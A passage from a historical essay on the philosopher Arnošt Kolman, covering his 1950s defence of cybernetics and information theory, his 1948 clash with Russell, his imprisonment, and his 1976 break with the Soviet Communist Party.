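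The definition was an answer to "Materialist", who had accused cyberneticists of ignoring differences in kind. Kolman replied that they could compare the quantities as long as they remembered the differences. This is hard to reconcile with his attacks in the 1930s on mathematicians for studying forms apart from things, since cybernetics did so on purpose. He argued that all these processes belong to one material world, with the same quantitative laws at work in different kinds of matter. The same argument seems to apply to some of the people he had denounced.

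Kolman placed two theories at the core of cybernetics, one of information and one of control, and introduced them with James Watt's governor for the steam engine. Two weights spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows, they drop and open the valve again. In Kolman's terms, the engine passes the governor the information that its speed has changed, and the governor replaces a person who would otherwise have to turn the valve and do the mental work of watching the engine.

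An autopilot does the same with more parts. A gyroscope detects that the aircraft has left its course and sends an electrical signal, which the system amplifies to move the rudder or another control surface. Feedback matches the rudder's movement to the aircraft's deviation, so the aircraft does not rock from side to side.

To explain information, Kolman imagined a book of 1,024 pages with a picture on one unknown page. A reader who checks each page in turn may need 1,024 answers. A reader who flicks through the first half to see whether the picture is there, and then keeps dividing the part that contains it in two, needs only ten yes-or-no answers, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. This reader may still have to turn nearly all the pages, so the method reduces the number of answers rather than the effort. Kolman used the example to show that the number of answers does not depend on what the picture shows.

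Sobolev and colleagues gave the general rule. If there are *n* equally likely possibilities, the information needed to pick one out is log₂ *n* binary digits, which for the book is ten. If the possibilities have different probabilities *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, the measure is the entropy:

*H* = −(*P*₁ log₂ *P*₁ + *P*₂ log₂ *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ log₂ *P*ₙ)

Suppose there is an even chance that the picture is on the first page, and the other 1,023 pages share the remaining half equally. Then *H* is about six. A sensible reader checks the first page first, which finds the picture half the time. Otherwise, the reader needs about ten more answers.

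Kolman also used the yes-or-no answer to defend symbolic logic, which treats statements as formulas. His example was a switching circuit, in which a switch has a "resistance" of 0 if it lets current through and 1 if it does not. Two switches with resistances *X* and *Y* have a combined resistance of *X* + *Y* in series (where 1 + 1 = 1), which is 0 only if both let current through, and *X* · *Y* in parallel, which is 0 if either does. Logicians use the same rules to combine true and false statements, so an engineer can design a circuit on paper without building one to test it. In 1931 Kolman had complained that Frege and Russell were turning mathematics into an empty tautology. He still rejected Western logicians' philosophical conclusions, but now insisted that their methods had been proven in practice.

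### The mouse and the brain

Kolman used a toy as his test case for comparing machines with living things. He described an open aluminium box divided by partitions into 25 cells. An iron mouse with a tail and whiskers started in one cell, and a piece of iron "bacon" lay in the farthest. On its first run, the mouse wandered through all the cells and took 120 seconds to reach the bacon. On its second, it followed the shortest route and took 15 seconds.

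Kolman wrote that an English firm called "Berkley" made the toy and hired it out to schools to demonstrate conditioned reflexes. It sounds very like the mouse that the American engineer Claude Shannon had built at Bell Laboratories. Kolman may have confused the toy's maker with the American writer Edmund Berkeley, whom "Materialist" had quoted on thinking machines.

Kolman thought it ridiculous to say that the mouse or the machine controlling it had acquired a conditioned reflex or had a memory. But he thought it reasonable to say that lasting electrical connections had formed in the machine, and that because of them the mouse made no unnecessary movements the second time. He considered the processes in the machine analogous to an animal's reflexes, but not identical to them.

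He accepted such analogies only when the resemblance came from the internal relations of the things compared, since a chance likeness proves nothing. Even then, an analogy held only within limits. His best example was the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out much of the theory of electromagnetism by comparing the field to an incompressible fluid, while stressing that electricity is not a fluid.

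The brain resembled a computer in that a nerve fires completely or not at all, much as a switch is on or off. Sobolev and colleagues added that a nerve cell fires when enough signals from its neighbours reach it within a short time, and then cannot fire again for a moment. They also listed differences that Kolman left out. A brain can lose some cells with no visible effect, while a single failed part can stop a computer.

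Kolman also discussed experiments on memory in which psychologists ask people to learn fifty random syllables and test them every few days. The average results give a curve of forgetting, which he said could also be derived from theory. He thought information theory could describe this only as a first approximation, because a machine's storage has fixed properties, whereas people form connections even between nonsense syllables, which changes their rate of forgetting. He also wrote that "memory" was the right word for a computer's storage and that no better one existed. This is hard to reconcile with his scorn for anyone who said the mouse's machine had a memory, because if the word describes what storage does, that machine had one too.

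### Thinking machines

Kolman wrote that technology, from the flint tool to the combine harvester, had so far extended the human hand, and that it was now beginning to extend the brain too and take over part of its work. He cited Marx in support, who had called machines organs of the human brain made by human hands, but said only that Marx "probably" meant that the brain could be extended in the same way.

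Kolman had practical uses in mind. A forecast of the next day's weather took about two weeks to calculate by ordinary methods, too late to be useful, but a computer could calculate it in about two hours. Scholars had published 7,281 works on zinc between 1726 and 1926 and another 19,431 in the next twenty years, and a machine that sorted index cards could find in seconds the few that a chemist needed. He also mentioned a machine that read printed text aloud for blind people and another that translated inelegantly but intelligibly. Computers could already do part of their own programming, and he expected them to do more.

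Kolman did not think that machines could take over all of a mathematician's work. He based this on a discovery by Andrei Markov, Pyotr Novikov and other Soviet mathematicians that some classes of problems have no general algorithm, meaning no single procedure that solves every case. For example, a list of rules might allow certain strings of letters to be swapped for others, such as *ab* for *ba*. For some lists, no procedure can correctly determine, for every pair of words, whether the rules can turn one word into the other. Kolman concluded that people must solve such problems case by case.

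The theorem does not support this, because it applies to a mathematician following a procedure as much as to a machine. Kolman needed the further premise that people can solve cases no machine can, and he gave no reason to believe it. A machine can also take the cases one at a time. In the word puzzle, it can try longer and longer sequences of swaps, and it will eventually connect the two words if the rules allow it. If they do not, the search may never end, but a mathematician may also fail to find an answer. Alan Turing had pointed out in 1950 that people had proved limits for machines but only assumed that the human mind had none.

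Kolman also thought that machines could make a conjecture in number theory more credible, but never settle it. However, a single counterexample disproves a conjecture, and in 1966 a computer search found one to Euler's claim that no fifth power is the sum of two, three or four positive fifth powers: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Computers now also prove open conjectures.

Sobolev and colleagues reached much the same conclusion as Kolman, but for different reasons. They argued that a machine could no more replace the brain than an excavator could replace the hand, and that it would never do creative work, because the brain has an enormous number of connections and can improve itself. This suggests that the machines of 1955 fell far short of a brain, but it does not show that every later machine must.

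Kolman's only warning about the social effects of cybernetics was that, in capitalist countries, the threat of losing their jobs to machines served to frighten educated workers into obeying the ruling class. He was more concerned with how the threat was used than with whether it would come true, and he claimed without evidence that the opposite was the case in the Soviet Union. He did not warn in the article that machines might escape human control.

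### An old style in a new cause

Kolman's conclusions were new, but he argued much as he had in the 1930s. He backed his use of analogy with an example from Stalin, who had compared the revolutionary movement in Germany in the 1840s with that in Russia after 1900. He suggested that people who rejected all analogies between living and non-living things were often hiding a form of vitalism, the belief that life depends on something beyond matter. Critics usually accused cybernetics of idealism, and Kolman's argument meant that they now had to show they were not idealists themselves.

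Kolman also drew on Cold War rivalry. Some critics had called cybernetics a weapon against the teachings of Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist whose work on reflexes had become Soviet orthodoxy. Kolman answered that the enemy would hardly found institutes and hold congresses just to discredit Pavlov when cheaper propaganda would do. The argument is weak, since people do spend money on bad ideas, but it let a loyal communist take an American science seriously because the Americans did. Peters sees it as a way of using the West's hostile image to defend cybernetics.

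In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, Gerovitch calls this the "newspeak" defence of cybernetics, after George Orwell's name for an official language. The description fits, although Kolman went further than defending cybernetics required. He also criticised Soviet philosophers for rejecting relativity and quantum physics outright, instead of only the idealist conclusions that others drew from them. He did not mention his own part in earlier campaigns.

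Peters also objects to Kolman's history of cybernetics, which has a long list of Russian forerunners. The list is certainly padded, but Peters exaggerates when he writes that Kolman included only two people from west of Berlin, Wiener and the émigré Nikolas Rashevsky. Kolman also credited Ampère with the name "cybernetics", discussed the calculating machines of Pascal and Leibniz, and cited Shannon. Kolman placed Wiener at Columbia University, although Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Peters suspects that Kolman did this deliberately, because Columbia's Russian centre had been a target of Senator McCarthy, but few readers would have caught such a faint hint, and a slip is more likely.

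Kolman kept writing about cybernetics for years. *Cybernetics — Marxism — Jurisprudence* (Csizmas, 1971) lists a German version of the article in the East Berlin paper *Forum* in 1955, a piece on the philosophical and social problems of cybernetics in a Prague weekly in 1959, and another on its possibilities in 1964. In 1963 he and Aksel Berg, the admiral who headed the Academy's council on cybernetics, published a collection called *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*. By then Kolman had admirers in East Germany. Csizmas quotes the dissident chemist Robert Havemann repeating a remark that Soviet philosophy had only one visible star, apparently Kolman.

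## Kolman against his own party: 1948, 1968 and 1976

Kolman first fell out with the party in 1948, six years before he took up cybernetics. He was in charge of propaganda for the Czechoslovak communists at the time. Květoslav Chvatík, a philosopher of art who read him as a schoolboy and later worked under him, estimated in the Czech literary magazine Host (2005) that Kolman brought out about fifty publications in Prague between 1945 and 1948. They included a logic textbook, an explanation of relativity and a translation of *Broučci*, a devout Czech children's classic, from which he cut God. Kolman told an interviewer that he was a communist first, and only then a university professor and a human being.

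### The speech in Amsterdam

The Tenth International Congress of Philosophy met in Amsterdam from 11 to 18 August 1948, six months after the communists took power in Prague. On 16 August Kolman spoke on "The Tasks of Contemporary Philosophy in the Struggle for New Humanism". Bertrand Russell, whose logic Kolman had been attacking since 1931, took part in the discussion.

Two texts of the speech survive, and Mácha points out that they have no sentence in common. The text in the congress *Proceedings* of 1949 is mild. In nine short paragraphs, Kolman called for a new humanism of peace and friendship, carried by the working masses. He regretted the pessimism of fashionable philosophy and praised the Russian nation, but he did not mention Russell.

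The other text appeared on 18 August in *Tvorba*, a Czech party journal. In Mácha's English translation, Kolman accused the philosophers of capitalist countries of worshipping two idols. The first was existentialism, which he placed in a cave full of robots and poison gas, from which it spat out atomic bombs and taught people that existence was meaningless. The second was "logicism", his name for the philosophy of Russell and Rudolf Carnap. He pictured it as a huge transparent tank full of symbols without content, somewhere beyond space and time. This repeated his old charge of mathematical fetishism, but he now put the political conclusion first. He wrote that both idols distracted people from the struggle for a better world, and that American imperialists had taken over the role of Nazi Germany. Even this text ended with an appeal to philosophers of every belief, Christians included, to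 unite against a common enemy.

Russell's answer is hard to explain if Kolman read out the mild text. Russell told him to ask his employers in Prague to send someone "not so crude" next time. According to the American philosopher Sidney Hook, who was there, Russell then concluded by induction that the "higher values" of the Soviet Union must include the absence of free speech, artificial famines and slave labour camps. Frederick Copleston, a historian of philosophy, recalled in 1971 that Russell also brought up Jan Masaryk, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, who had died in a fall from a window that March. Kolman remembered Russell calling him an employee of the Soviet secret police. Mácha finds no evidence that he was one at the time. Hook later wrote that the attack won Kolman some sympathy.

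Mácha argues that the *Tvorba* article is closer than the *Proceedings* text to what Kolman said. Hook reported that Kolman had denounced Jean-Paul Sartre, Russell and John Dewey by name, and all three names are in *Tvorba* but not in the *Proceedings*. *Time* quoted Kolman as calling existentialism a "sly apology for capitalism", a phrase from *Tvorba*. In the official report of the discussion, Russell defends formal logic against Kolman, and only the *Tvorba* text attacks formal logic.

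Kolman probably drew on both texts, though the *Tvorba* article is the better guide to his tone. *Time* also quoted a line about a "rapacious principle" whose symbol was the abdomen, which comes from the last sentence of the *Proceedings* text. Hook remembered praise for the "Slavonic nations" and for the works of Marx, Lenin and Stalin, which appear only in the *Proceedings* text. *Time* seems to have made Kolman sound a little cruder than he was. It reported him as saying that all non-Marxist philosophies were fascist and imperialist, while in *Tvorba* he allowed that many Western philosophers served imperialism with the best intentions.

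The dates may explain why there are two texts. *Tvorba* printed its version two days after the speech, so Kolman had probably written it before he left Prague. Mácha doubts that he could have submitted a paper for the *Proceedings* afterwards, because he was under arrest by October. One guess is that the mild text is a summary he wrote for the organisers in advance.

### Arrest and the Lubyanka

Shortly after his return, Kolman criticised the Czechoslovak party in *Tvorba* for admitting new members without restriction. He also criticised its two most powerful men, Klement Gottwald, who had become president of the country that June, and Rudolf Slánský, the party's general secretary. Police arrested him in October and sent him to Moscow.

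Kolman was not a dissident in the later sense. He had not asked for free speech or rival parties, and he wanted the party to be more selective than its leaders did. Chvatík writes that the authorities supposedly jailed him for criticising Gottwald's policy "from the left", and Mácha considers him in some ways more radical than Stalin. It is less clear why a quarrel about Czechoslovak membership rules led to a Soviet prison.

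In his 1976 letter of resignation, reprinted in Intercontinental Press (1976), Kolman wrote that he had spent three and a half years in the Lubyanka without trial, three of them in solitary confinement. The claim that he had no trial, public or secret, rests on his own word, but he addressed the letter to the head of the Soviet party, whose officials could check it against the files. A term of three and a half years also supports a release in the first half of 1952. Chvatík's figure of four years is probably rounded. Slánský's arrest in November 1951 may have helped Kolman, since one of the men he had attacked was now officially a traitor.

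The authorities exiled Kolman's wife and small daughter to Ulyanovsk, on the Volga, where he said they lived in appalling conditions. None of this shook his faith at the time. By his own account he had worshipped Stalin like a god, and he defended Stalin's genius to sceptical cellmates.

### Director in Prague

Kolman returned to Prague in 1959 to direct the Institute of Philosophy, three years after Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes. By then Kolman had turned against Stalinist dogma, but Kovaly finds only minor changes in his philosophy.

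Chvatík's recollections in Host support this. He describes the new director as a small, tireless man who was always organising something or arguing. Kolman neither drank nor smoked, and did not want the villas that other senior officials acquired. He could not understand Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger or Sartre, and regarded their work as "bourgeois idealism", much as he had regarded Luzin's. But he was very tolerant of colleagues who took them seriously, including Karel Kosík.

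He also protected Chvatík. Jiří Hendrych, the second most powerful man in the country, had called Chvatík's work on the Czech avant-garde of the 1920s and 1930s "revisionist", meaning that it departed from Marxist doctrine. The critic Ladislav Štoll then attacked Chvatík at a national conference, where custom required Chvatík to confess his errors. When Chvatík refused, Štoll asked Kolman to dismiss him, but Kolman refused.

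Kolman told Štoll that he could not dismiss a man whom Moscow had praised. The Soviet party's theoretical journal had praised Chvatík's contribution at a congress in Athens, where he had argued with an American nun about whether beauty has an objective basis. She said that it came from God, and he said that it came from nature. Chvatík thought Kolman was probably the only person in Prague who read the journal. Kolman also got Chvatík's book published, although he disliked modern art and had condemned all of it before 1948 as a product of Western decay.

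Chvatík had reason to be generous to the man who saved his job, and he adds that Kolman and Štoll disliked each other. Still, the story shows a change in Kolman's conduct. He deferred to Moscow's opinion as he had in the 1930s, but now he used it to keep a colleague in his post.

Kolman dated his retirement to 1963. Chvatík thinks Kolman's memoirs make his departure from Prague sound better than it was. As Chvatík remembers it, the party removed Kolman from the city for a second time, though far more gently, because Kolman had complained that a new school had too many portraits of Antonín Novotný, the party leader and president.

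### The Prague Spring

Kolman was a pensioner in Moscow when Alexander Dubček replaced Novotný as party leader in January 1968 and began the reforms known as the Prague Spring. He later called that year the real turning point of his life. In his letter of resignation he wrote that he had seen "with my own eyes" how enthusiastically people supported the reforms, so he must have visited Czechoslovakia that year. Chvatík says only that he welcomed the Prague Spring while living in the Soviet Union. Neither account mentions a speech, an article or a protest, so his support seems to have been largely private.

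His son-in-law, the nuclear physicist František Janouch, took far greater risks. Janouch had joined the party at 17, studied in Leningrad and married Kolman's daughter Ada. According to Memory of Nations' oral-history profile *Měl jsem rád Rusy, ne stalinský socialismus* (2015), he chaired the party committee at the nuclear research institute in Řež, near Prague, in 1968. The committee demanded a party congress and the removal of all party officials, and wanted to end the party's monopoly on power. After the Soviet-led invasion that August, Janouch wrote to scientists in East and West asking them to protest.

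The party expelled Janouch in April 1970, and he lost his job that autumn. He translated physics articles for a living and collected money for the families of political prisoners. After three years of petitions and complaints, the authorities let him go abroad to get rid of him. He and his family spent a year in Denmark and then moved to Sweden, where they asked for asylum. Kolman remained a member of the Soviet party throughout these years.

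### The letter to Brezhnev

In 1976 Kolman managed to join his family in Sweden, where he too asked for asylum. On 22 September he resigned from the Soviet Communist Party in an open letter to Leonid Brezhnev. He gave his age as 84, though he was 83 until December. *The Times* of London published the letter, slightly shortened, on 6 October. It also appeared in Britain's *Socialist Worker* ten days later and in *Intercontinental Press*, a Trotskyist weekly in New York, on 25 October.

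Trotsky's followers had good reason to like it. Kolman argued that the Soviet Union was no longer socialist because "privileged castes" of party and state officials had replaced the old capitalists and landowners. Trotsky had also blamed a privileged bureaucracy for betraying the revolution. Kolman wrote that the party had long since stopped being a political party, and that its members, congresses and even Central Committee had virtually no influence on policy, which Brezhnev decided personally.

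Kolman wrote that after Khrushchev's revelations about Stalin, he began to understand how distorted the party was. He lost his remaining illusions when Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia and, as he put it, turned it into a colony. In the Soviet Union, voters could choose only the candidates put before them, workers could not strike, and tens of thousands of dissidents were in jails, camps and psychiatric hospitals. He listed peoples who suffered discrimination, including Crimean Tatars, Volga Germans and Jews, and called the country as much a "prison of the nations" as tsarist Russia had been.

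He also complained of rising prices, shoddy goods and farms that could not grow enough potatoes. But he credited the Soviet Union with ending illiteracy and raising living standards for much of the population. His prediction that it would occupy Romania and Yugoslavia proved wrong.

Some of his reasons were personal. Kolman wrote that people in Moscow were again hiding their manuscripts and losing touch with friends, as they had under Stalin, and that the state refused them visas to visit relatives abroad. His own daughter was abroad. He also wrote that Stalin had murdered his brother, a founder of the Czechoslovak communist youth league, and that his sister had died in a Nazi concentration camp.

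Kolman insisted that he was leaving the party for the sake of socialism, which he had discovered in 1910. He wrote that staying would betray its ideals. He accepted a share of responsibility for what the party had become and mentioned his "mistakes", but did not say in the published text what they were. He signed the letter "Academician". On 9 December the Czechoslovak government took away his membership of the Academy of Sciences.

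### The memoirs

Janouch also helped get Kolman's memoirs published. He sent the Russian manuscript, about 900 pages long, to the Czech novelist Ota Filip, who handled Slavic literature for the publisher S. Fischer in Frankfurt. In a letter to the Czech publisher, also printed in Host, Filip recalled reading the manuscript in 1977 and turning it down. Fischer had published Trotsky, and Kolman did not compare well with him. After rereading Trotsky and then reading books by Soviet dissidents and camp survivors, Filip decided that nobody had described the system from the viewpoint of an obedient official in its middle or upper-middle ranks, the kind of official without whom Stalin could not have ruled. He wrote a second report and persuaded Fischer to publish the book.

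The titles used in the various editions all spread the blame over a generation. The German subtitle means "we should not have lived like that", which is also the title of the Russian edition. The Czech edition is called *Zaslepená generace* ("The Blinded Generation"). The German paperback of 1982 adds a dialogue in which Janouch questions Kolman, titled *Wie habt ihr so leben können?* ("How could you live like that?", with a plural "you").

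In the memoirs Kolman condemned Stalinism and its revival under Brezhnev. He did not accept that the October Revolution had been pointless, that Lenin was to blame for Stalin's terror or that Marxism was fundamentally wrong. He also did not think a choice of parties would fix the system, arguing that rival parties in Britain, France and the United States did not stop the ruling class from becoming corrupt and putting its own interests first. Mácha notes that Kolman admired Lenin for the rest of his life.

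Chvatík used Kolman's own philosophy to answer him. Kolman had always taught that practice was the test of truth, and in sixty years the Soviet Union had failed to feed its population properly, while a skilled worker in Western Europe usually had a car and a refrigerator. In his memoirs, Kolman also described an argument in which he told Norbert Wiener that Western society rested on exploitation, oppression and violence. Chvatík was astonished that Kolman did not see that these words better fitted a state that had held him for years without trial. The objection is strong. Kolman was right that elections do not prevent corruption, but they let people remove corrupt rulers, and he had just complained to Brezhnev that Soviet citizens had no way to do this.

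He was also more willing to express regret about the system than to discuss the people he had harmed. The published letter names none of the mathematicians or geneticists he attacked, and Yushkevich reported that he always claimed to remember nothing definite about the Luzin affair. Filip, who judged him only from the manuscript, thought that Kolman had sometimes played a "more than shameful" part, both for the cause and out of a desire for power. Chvatík, who knew him, considered him honest and unselfish but blinded by ideology. These views can be reconciled, since a man who does not want material privileges may still want power.

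Opinions of his ability differ just as widely. Mácha reports that many people saw Kolman as a talentless ideologue, but he himself finds Kolman's writings unusually learned for the Eastern bloc. Ernest Gellner, a British philosopher and anthropologist who grew up in Prague, wrote in 1958 that Kolman was "clearly a man of very considerable philosophic sophistication". He added that Kolman defended Marxism with arguments from other philosophies, which seemed odd coming from a Marxist. This is compatible with Kovaly's finding that Kolman never left Marxism, because Gellner was describing Kolman's arguments rather than his beliefs.
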